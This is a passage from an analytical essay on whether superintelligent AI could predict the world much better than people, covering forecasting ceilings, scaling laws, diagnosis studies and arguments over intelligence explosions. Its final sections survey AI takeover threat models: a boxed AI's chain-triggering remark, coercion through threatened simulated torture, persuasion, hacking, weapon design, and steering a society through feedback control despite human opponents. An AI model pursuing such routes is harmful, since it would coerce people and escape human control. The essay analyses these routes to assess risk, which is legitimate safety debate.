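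The highest estimate of the ceiling for forecasting comes from an analogy with chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn head start would have been enough for the human to win. Computers can now give top players a head start of about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns because the figure is still rising. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If Samotsvety is like the champion and the professionals are like average grandmasters, the ceiling for forecasting would be around 85.

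Alexander illustrates these numbers with an imagined prediction market at 50% for an event that then happens. On average, an AI at the three ceilings would have given the event a 54%, 56% or 62% chance, respectively.

These gains seem tiny, but the averages are misleading. Suppose an AI looks at many events that the market puts at 50%. It gives half of them 64% and the other half 36%, and it is perfectly calibrated. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first half and 36% from the second, so its average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54%. An AI at the lowest ceiling could therefore differ from the market by 14 percentage points every time. The same calculation for all three gives:

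| Anchor | Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Possible forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.22 |
| Computers against chess champions | 85 | 62% | 25% or 75% | 0.19 |

The market's expected score on these events is 0.25, while an effectively omniscient system would score close to zero. Someone choosing where to build a factory would gain a lot from an adviser who could revise a 50% risk estimate to either 25% or 75%. But even at the most generous of Alexander's ceilings, that adviser would still leave about three-quarters of the market's squared error.

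### How far to trust the anchors

Alexander made some of the conversions with rough arithmetic that relied on AI, and he says the total could differ greatly from all three of these numbers.

Two of the anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The team's score of 50 comes from its own account of its record, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 might be more realistic. At 40, the team would be only 5 points above the professionals, and adding that gap again would put the ceiling at 45 instead of 65. The chess anchor, which gives the highest ceiling, adds three times the gap to Samotsvety's score. That ceiling would be 95, or nearly perfect foresight, if the team scores 50, but 55, a modest improvement on people, if it scores 40.

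Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, because a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answered that he was using chess only to learn how far the best humans are from perfection, not how easily AI could get there. A deeper problem with the comparison is that all errors in chess are avoidable in principle, whereas part of a forecaster's error comes from irreducible uncertainty. Chess players can see everything that matters on the board, and chance plays no part. We therefore can't learn from chess how large the irreducible part of a forecaster's error is, which was the original question.

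The anchors also treat all questions alike, which Alexander knows is a simplification. He suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend very little on chance, since someone who fully understood AI and economics could work it out. That seems optimistic, because the answer could depend on wars, laws and inventions before then. But he is probably right that the room for improvement varies a lot between questions, and that on some geopolitical questions a superintelligence may beat people by far more than the average suggests.

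### Forecasts about what would happen if

Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen. An agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one, and the evidence that AI can predict this well is weaker.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the probability of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next US election. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

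Even a perfect conditional forecast may not help with a decision. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues after the election, a Democratic win will predict a bad economy without causing it. A causal forecast would estimate what difference the win itself makes.

A forecaster could split the question into many conditional ones, comparing a Democratic and a Republican win when the economy was already weak, then when it was strong, and so on for other circumstances. Ten circumstances with two possibilities each make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but not for an AI. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also has the weakness Dominitz and Manski described, because it gives the right answer only if the list includes every circumstance that affects both the election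 and the economy.

An election can't be rerun to check a causal forecast, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game and play on from that point many times, with and without one change. The difference in outcomes is the true causal effect, which they can compare with the AI's prediction. Freeciv is much simpler than the world, so a good score would not prove that AI can predict the effects of a real policy. But if AI does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones even in Freeciv, it probably does in politics too.

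### Forecasting AI itself

Both human and AI forecasters have been poor at predicting progress in AI. In the early summer of 2026, the best of both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The fluid-flow proof in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November solved two of them.

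One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. It is more worrying that, according to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts don't think this shows a problem with the forecasters, and forecasts about AI do tend to fail together. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, dozens of separate predictions will all be too low for the same reason.

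If the bias is real, though, AI forecasters are not epistemically efficient on this subject, because people can predict which way the AI forecasts will be wrong. Some of the uncertainty about AI progress would also be epistemic, meaning that better forecasting could reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then fail for at least one important subject, although their example was elections.

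Long-term forecasts are even harder to assess. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody will know the answer for fourteen years.

### What a plateau would look like

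If the Metaculus trend of 0.9 points a month continues, bots will gain about 11 points in a year. An 11-point lead over the professionals would be well beyond what chance would explain in a 99-question contest. It would also be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor if it held on geopolitical questions and didn't come only from better calibration. In July 2026, Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive one within two.

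If forecasting accuracy reached a plateau, the bot team would stay within a few points of the professionals for several seasons while new models kept improving at other difficult tasks. Giving the bots more computation or research time would no longer help. Bots from different companies would give almost the same probabilities, and adding the professionals' forecasts to theirs would not improve accuracy.

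The professionals' own use of AI could make the bots seem to have stopped improving when they haven't. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older language model made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Good Judgment, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues for combining superforecasters with AI. If professionals start from the best bot's answer, the gap will stay near zero however good the bots become. To detect progress, Metaculus would need a fixed comparison, such as a team that works without AI or an old bot with access to the same news.

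Even if the bots' accuracy did plateau, the cause could be the evidence available to them rather than a limit on prediction itself. Tournament bots work mainly from public information and have little time for each question. A superintelligence might commission a poll, buy satellite images or break into a ministry's computers, and any of these could make more accurate forecasts possible. Bots that learned from the same texts could also miss the same things and agree on the wrong probability, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge agreed on the wrong grades.

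Freeciv could help here too, because researchers can play many games from the same saved position to estimate the best possible forecast. If one civilisation wins 700 of 1,000 games, that forecast is about 70%. An AI that forecasts 70% has no room left to improve, while one that forecasts 55% does. Researchers can't run this check in tournaments about real events, such as elections, because each event happens only once.

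## Does more intelligence buy less and less knowledge?

If forecasting bots do stop improving, some people will conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns. The phrase covers three different claims:

| Claim | What gets smaller |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to computing | The ability an AI gains from each extra unit of computing power |
| Diminishing returns to ability | The knowledge an AI gains from each extra unit of ability |
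| Diminishing returns to knowledge | The success an AI gains from each extra piece of knowledge |

All three claims might be true for a farmer who relies on weather forecasts. A computer ten times faster might run only a slightly better weather model, a much better model might add only a day to the forecast, and an extra day's warning might not save the harvest. But evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others. Effective omniscience depends mostly on returns to ability. Poor returns to computing would make a very able AI expensive, and poor returns to knowledge would make it less powerful, but neither would make the answers to its questions unknowable.

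### What ten times as much computing buys

Researchers have measured returns to computing most carefully in language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave that token a probability of 50%, and 0 if it always gave it 100%.

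In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team designed with its help:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Ten times as many parameters multiply the middle term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46:

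| Parameters | Middle term |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 |

Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore lowers the loss by 0.19, but going from 100 billion to 1 trillion lowers it by only 0.04. More training text shrinks the last term in a similar way.

The 1.69 never shrinks because it is an estimate of the entropy of text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. People can finish a sentence such as "I had lunch with" in thousands of ways. Even with unlimited parameters and training text, a model would typically give the actual next token a probability of only about 18% (e^−1.69). The q(1 − q) term in the expected Brier score is likewise the error that remains for an ideal predictor.

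Nobody has observed this minimum, however. The 1.69 is the value that the fitted curve approaches, and researchers at Epoch AI got about 1.82 when they refitted the data in 2024. The minimum also applies only to a predictor that sees just the preceding text, and someone who could also ask the writer questions would do better.

Steeply diminishing returns to computing need not stop progress, because the amount of computing is growing so fast. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. Together, these trends are equivalent to about 11 times as much computing each year. Even if each equal step in ability required ten times as much computing, AI could still advance roughly one step a year.

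Spending can't grow like that for long. But by the same authors' estimate, better hardware and algorithms alone would reduce the cost of a fixed task about fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Why chess ratings rose in a straight line

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue that AI would not improve itself explosively. In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he pointed out that chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially.

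Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like this too. If an AI's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow over time T like T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. He found this very plausible but acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

His argument is about speed and doesn't imply a ceiling, since T × log(T) grows without limit. It also depends on the scale of measurement. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so they are 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. So if a player's rating rises at a constant rate, the player's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

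The same difficulty affects nearly every claim about diminishing returns to computing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. Without one, the same progress can look like a slowdown on one chart and an acceleration on another.

### The argument from evolution

Felten's argument favours the outcome that Yudkowsky (2013) calls an "intelligence fizzle" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908 units. If it adds those to the original 1,000, it gets back the logarithm of 1,006.908, about 6.915, and another round adds almost nothing.

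Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement to an AI would lead, on average, to more or less than one further improvement of the same size. He compares this to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average. In the first human-made reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against steeply falling returns is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. People then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to increase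 both its size and its speed, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

He calls the short form of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it has gaps. Time is a poor measure of evolutionary effort, because population size and the strength of selection also vary. Much of what separates us from *Homo erectus* may be due to language and accumulated culture rather than better individual brains. The evidence still counts against the view that returns had already collapsed below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about returns above that level, and it concerns ability and success, not how much an ideal reasoner could learn from given evidence.

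### Models that predict text equally well

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for judging AI progress by how well models predict text. He thinks most other methods in modern AI simply harness the intelligence gained by training a predictor on a vast body of data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's private computer code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This modest-looking gain accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do.

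Part of that change came from elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of ability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the figures:

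| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but differed by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The Chinchilla formula could therefore predict loss with complete accuracy and still be a poor guide to how capable AI will become. A scaling law describes the returns to one way of using computing power, and developers can switch to another when those returns fall.

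Measured progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But these trends are per year, and developers were also spending more each year, so returns per unit of computing could still have fallen.

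### Making the ball rounder

None of this shows how much more a smarter AI would know. In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes at length, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, gave a reason to doubt that it would know much more. He says intelligence is a conversion ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill. Such a ratio has a best possible value, so he thinks intelligence can't keep increasing until a machine has an IQ of 10,000. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, and once the ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference.

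Suppose the evidence on a question contains 100 useful clues. A superintelligence could find only five more than a person who uses 95 of them, but 99 more than a person who uses just one. Chollet believes the smartest people are close to the first case, though not quite at the limit. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky placed even Einstein near the second. They disagree about a matter of fact, and the answer may vary by question.

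Noah Smith had already suggested that this varies by task. He thinks people may be near the theoretical maximum at a few things they are specialised for, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements. That could explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but like any other clever person when he recommends a film. AI may become far better than Tao at mathematics but perhaps never much better than a thoughtful friend at choosing where to have lunch.

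Chollet accepts that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He doesn't count these as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of the same benefits from notebooks, computers and other tools. But for how much an AI could know, it doesn't matter whether its advantage comes from intelligence or from memory. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the idea that tools give people most of these benefits, because mathematicians had computers for decades and still missed proofs that followed from their own axioms.

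Even slight improvements in accuracy can matter when a task has many steps. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time can take about 10 steps before the chance of at least one mistake reaches 10%. At 99.9%, they can take about 105. On a test of single steps, the improvement would be less than one percentage point.

### What an AI gains by rewriting itself

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) tries to show more exactly where the limit lies. It replies to Bostrom's worry that an AI might use each gain in intelligence to improve itself further and quickly surpass everyone. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But resistance might also grow in proportion to intelligence,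 because the AI makes the easy improvements first. In that case, doubling intelligence doubles both effort and resistance, so intelligence grows only at a constant rate.

To find out how resistance behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which an AI would need for almost any goal. He models the predictor as a Bayesian reasoner. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it as data arrive. This gives the AI four things to improve:

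| What the AI could improve | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | Perfect Bayesian updating |
| Speed | The hardware it runs on |
| Prior | Only data can show that one prior is better than another |
| Data | No known limit |

A medical test shows how this works. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Of 10,000 patients, 90 will be ill and test positive, and 891 will be healthy and test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 90/981, or 9.2%, chance of being ill. A careless doctor might say 90%, an error that better reasoning would correct. Once the doctor has worked out the 9.2%, more thought can't improve the estimate, but a second, independent positive result would raise it to about 50%, and a third to 91%.

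Benthall concludes that changes to an AI's own software are very unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data. He concedes that his argument is not decisive.

The model understates the value of self-improvement because its Bayesian reasoner is logically omniscient and starts with a complete list of hypotheses. Real reasoners often fail because they never thought of the right hypothesis or couldn't work out its consequences. A physicist in 1900 had some of the evidence for general relativity, including the drift in Mercury's orbit, but not the theory. An AI that rewrote itself to search for hypotheses more effectively might find such theories without new data.

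The four factors also affect one another. An AI with better software can choose more informative measurements, so it may learn more from ten tests than one with worse software learns from fifty. Benthall recognises that the difficulty of getting data depends on the AI's surroundings, but does not try to estimate it.

### How far people are from the limit

Arguments like these show that there is a limit, but people could be almost anywhere below it. This is Sotala's main reply, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, to writers who think the world's unpredictability makes great intelligence nearly useless. Sotala accepts that the limits on prediction are real, but concludes that AI could still be substantially better than humans at simulating what might happen and at recognising patterns.

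One of his examples, taken from the psychologist Gary Klein, shows how people can overlook evidence in front of them. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

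Sotala uses the story to explain intuition, but it also shows room for better reasoning. The heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect were all evidence of a fire below, yet the lieutenant said he had not suspected one. A reasoner that could have put this evidence together in a second would have known more than he did from the same observations.

To find out how often this happens, we need to give people and AI the same problem and the same evidence and count the errors, because we can't judge frequency from a vivid case.

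### The same patients, more correct diagnoses

Medicine provides such a test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced the results of a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. The hard cases were 304 medical puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, describes the method. A doctor or AI first sees two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If a test isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the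 published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the top-ranked disease, one tracks the cost, and one checks for errors.

박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the October results:

| Diagnostician | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
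|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | 22% | – |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | – |
| Physicians in the emergency test | – | 47% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |

On the very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search were wrong 64% of the time and MAI-DxO was wrong 17% of the time, an error rate nearly three-quarters lower. The physicians could have asked for every finding that the AI asked for, so they were far less accurate than the available evidence allowed.

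The 2025 report also shows how much extra ability helps. Used alone, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of the cases correctly and o3 78.6%, although the two models have about the same loss. Some of that gain came from gathering more evidence, since o3 spent an average of $7,850 per patient and GPT-4o $2,745. But when MAI-DxO used o3, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly for $2,397 per patient, so a more able system learned much more than GPT-4o while spending less on tests. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the later improvement also came from better underlying models.

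The comparison favours the AI in some ways. As 박 notes, the physicians were generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle such difficult cases. A superintelligence would by definition have to beat those teams, and nobody tested that. The cases are also published, so an AI may have read some of the answers during training. Nori and colleagues set aside the newest 56 cases during development partly to check for this, but models from 2026 could have seen those too. Memorised answers are less likely to explain the AI's 33-point lead on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records rather than famous puzzles.

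More importantly for the question of omniscience, doctors had eventually identified the disease in each of the journal's puzzles, so a perfect diagnostician with the full file could score close to 100%. Many real patients never get a clear diagnosis, and no one has shown how accurate diagnosis could be for them. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study of emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model worked from patients' profiles and histories. It was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The smaller gap might mean that the thinner evidence left less to find, but the studies used different models and scoring methods.

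The AI's advantage in diagnosis is therefore strong evidence that people are not near the limit at every important task. It does not refute Chollet, since it might come mostly from remembering thousands of rare diseases, though the source makes little difference to patients.

### When knowing more doesn't help

A correct diagnosis is of limited use if the disease has no treatment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this kind of limit in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks we should ask how much we would gain from more intelligence, just as economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or machine. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots, and an AI that is already very intelligent may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else it needs.

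Amodei lists five things that could hold a powerful AI back, two of which limit what it can know. One is missing data. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner. The other is complexity, including chaos. He expects even a very powerful AI to predict a general chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

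The other three mostly limit what an AI can do with its knowledge. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, laws and habits prevent people from adopting good ideas, and some feats are physically impossible.

Suppose developing a drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of experiments and trials. An infinitely fast thinker would save only one year if it left the experiments unchanged. If it also designed experiments that took a third as long, the project would take three years. Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to matter a great deal at first, but he expects AI to find many such ways around them over time. He therefore thinks AI could still compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

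So far, the economy has changed less than AI's abilities. Noah Smith wrote in mid-2026 that AI had begun to outdo mathematicians, while productivity growth was decent but unremarkable and most people's working lives had barely changed. Extra intelligence may not be worth much, or adoption may just be slow. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom he quotes, blames governance and other frictions. The statistics aren't yet enough to tell these explanations apart, and neither one limits what an AI could know.

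Returns to knowledge can also be large. A small advantage may decide a contest, as in Gwern's chess example. Smith points out that developers can copy an AI as many times as their hardware allows. A thousand copies with the same knowledge could treat many more patients than one.

### Where to expect the most headroom

The room for improvement differs between domains. It should be largest where obtainable evidence settles the answer but people can't search, remember or calculate enough to find it, as in proving theorems and diagnosing rare diseases. The evidence needed to predict a child's school grades six years ahead is missing, so better reasoning about the same records would probably help much less.

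Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Noahpinion quotes, proposes that reasoning helps most where similar solutions give similar results and answers are easy to check, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. Like Heylighen, he thinks progress on complex systems such as economies depends on gathering new facts. This is a good guide to where AI will improve fastest, since easy checking gives it more practice, but a weaker guide to how capable AI could eventually become. The evidence might support a much better forecast for 2040 than anyone has made, even though nobody can quickly check it.

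Feedback also affects how good people become. Sotala cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which contrasts fields where experts perform well with fields where they perform badly:

| Experts perform well | Experts perform badly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Clinical psychologists |
| Chess masters | Court judges |
| Accountants | Parole officers |
| Livestock judges | Stock brokers |

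Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while court judges may never learn how a decision turned out. Where experts do badly, an AI may be able to do much better, because it could learn from the outcomes of millions of cases that no single judge sees. But experts may also do badly because the outcomes are unpredictable, as they seem to be for many events in individual lives.

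One way to tell whether people lack evidence or fail to use it is to give them help that adds no new facts about the case. Reference materials gave the physicians no new facts about their patients, but accuracy was 36% with the materials and 22% without. A gain like this shows that people were failing to use evidence they already had. If books, extra time and more capable AI all fail to improve the answers, but a new measurement does, the problem is probably a lack of evidence, in which case an AI would gain more from a new instrument than from more intelligence.

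## Would an AI need to be omniscient to be dangerous?

Most arguments about catastrophic risk from AI assume only that it could far outdo people at things like engineering, hacking or persuasion, though a few assume near-perfect foresight. A superintelligence may do little better than people on questions where the evidence is missing, but it might not need to answer those questions to do great harm.

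### Plans that depend on foresight

AI Impacts lists safety arguments that chaos might weaken. The clearest case is the argument that a boxed AI could make a single remark that sets off a chain of events ending in disaster, though AI Impacts admits that few people's worries depend on this scenario.

In another argument on the list, an AI threatens to simulate many copies of someone in their present situation and torture the copies unless the person obeys. The person can't tell whether they are the original or a copy, so they give in. AI Impacts thinks the threat is weaker if nobody can copy a brain accurately. But an inexact copy could still wonder whether it was the original, and a frightened person might give in to a bluff. The threat therefore depends more on what the person believes than on what the AI can predict.

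Most other routes to catastrophe require much less foresight than the single remark does:

| Route to catastrophe | What the AI would have to predict |
|---|---|
| One remark starts a long chain of events | Every link in the chain, because it cannot step in later |
| The AI tests sentences on an exact simulation of someone's brain | That person's reactions in detail |
| The AI persuades people by ordinary means | Roughly how people tend to react |
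| The AI breaks into computers or designs a weapon | How a machine or a molecule will behave, which it can often test |
| Large numbers of fast AIs outcompete people | The near future, with time to correct mistakes |
| The AI causes an accident | Nothing |

Only the single remark and the brain simulation need anything close to omniscience. Knowing the limits on prediction does little to establish whether the other routes are likely.

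### Ten trillion clever workers

Steven Byrnes made a similar point in his reply to Heninger and Johnson. He objected that their post mixed the question of what even a superintelligent AI could not do with the question of how far AI could surpass people. His example is an AI that imitates 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, who work together at 100 times human speed and control trillions of robots.

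In one year, this AI would do 10¹⁵ person-years of thinking, which would take today's eight billion people about 125,000 years. It still couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next summer, so it would not be omniscient. But there would clearly be a lot of room for it to be more capable than humans.

Byrnes thinks such an AI will eventually be possible, but his example is a thought experiment. It shows that an AI could be far superior to humans without being omniscient, not that anyone will build one. Some real evidence suggests that speed and numbers help. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the fluid-flow problem in September 2026 needed no new observations of the world.

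### Control in place of prediction

The LessWrong post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If chaos made too much of the world unpredictable for a superintelligence's plans to work, it should also have stopped people from building cities and flying to the Moon. Chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all of the world's predictable structure. The post argues that there is no good reason to assume this, especially since most people expect human science to keep advancing.

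An agent that can't predict a chaotic system can sometimes avoid it, as professional pinball players do. A reader of Heninger's post *You can't predict a game of pinball* pointed out that in many games, skilled players can keep scoring until the software crashes or they collapse from lack of sleep.

An agent can also suppress the chaos. The post quotes a line it attributes to John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control." A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough will hold it upright. For a single pendulum, which is easier to calculate, about 23 vibrations a second are enough if it is 10 cm long and its pivot moves 1 cm either side of the centre. Nobody has to predict or even measure the pendulum's motion.

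More often, an agent can watch what happens and correct for it. Suppose gusts push an aircraft 100 metres to the left or right at random every minute, and no pilot can predict which way. A pilot who never corrects the course will typically be about 1,000 metres off it after 100 minutes (100 × √100, because many of the pushes cancel out). A pilot who checks the instruments every minute and removes nine-tenths of the error will typically be about 100 metres off, however long the flight lasts.

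Feedback works even when errors grow on their own, as they do in chaotic systems. If an error of one metre doubled every minute, it would exceed 1,000 kilometres after 20 minutes. A pilot who brought the error back to one metre every minute would never be more than two metres off course. So an agent only needs to predict far enough ahead for its corrections to take effect.

This kind of control also has limits, because the agent has to stay in contact with the system and act faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts daily. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post found this mildly reassuring, because if an AI had to intervene repeatedly to control someone's mind, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free them.

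An AI's opponents can also use feedback. The same commenter argued that people who react faster than the AI does can undo its work, and that they can make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers. Having to act in secret would also make the AI's task harder, because someone might notice each correction. Engineers have shown many times that feedback can replace foresight in machines, but so far there is only an argument that an AI could steer a society full of opponents in the same way.

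### Is the world like a chess game?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, doubts that intelligence alone would give an AI that much control. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), he argues that a chess program can always improve by calculating more because the whole board is visible and the rules are simple. Generals and inventors don't have these advantages. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament, and Lee thinks a superintelligence would also need a lot of slow trial and error.

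Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge it required was scattered among millions of people. Rocket companies know how to build rockets and defence contractors know how to make weapons, and neither would willingly teach a rogue AI. Lee therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

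In an interview with Lee, Nick Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose designs that work despite uncertainty. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. Such designs might reduce the number of experiments needed, though nobody knows by how much.

One of Lee's readers objected that an agent can plan without seeing everything, by assigning probabilities to its opponent's possible moves. AI could already beat almost everyone at StarCraft, a war game in which players can't see all of each other's forces. This is evidence that hidden information doesn't protect people from a better player. But StarCraft has fixed rules and an AI can practise it endlessly, neither of which is true of taking over the world.

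In his 2023 essay, Lee suspected that on many tasks AI would level off around human performance once it reached the frontier of human knowledge, but in 2026 AI proved theorems that no human had been able to prove. His point about resources doesn't depend on that prediction. He developed that point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review in Understanding AI of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

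The book argues that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee asks how a superintelligence could then learn to design new life forms in about a week, as Yudkowsky and Soares guess it might. These claims are compatible, since an engineer can design an aircraft without predicting how birds will evolve. But Lee is probably right that new organisms would often surprise their designer, and that finding out how they behave would take time.

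In chess, both sides start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power themselves. Their ideas depended on factories, uranium and intercepted messages, which elected leaders controlled.

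Lee also says that a person facing a chess program can easily avoid humiliation by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so the question would then be whether the best AI could defeat people advised by the second-best.

This would be a good defence if the gap between the AIs stayed small and the second-best AI was trustworthy. But both might have the same faults if developers trained them in similar ways. A rogue AI's initial disadvantage would also shrink if people had already given AI systems money, machines and authority. Both sides rely mainly on argument, since nobody has seen such a contest.

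### Who would have the power?

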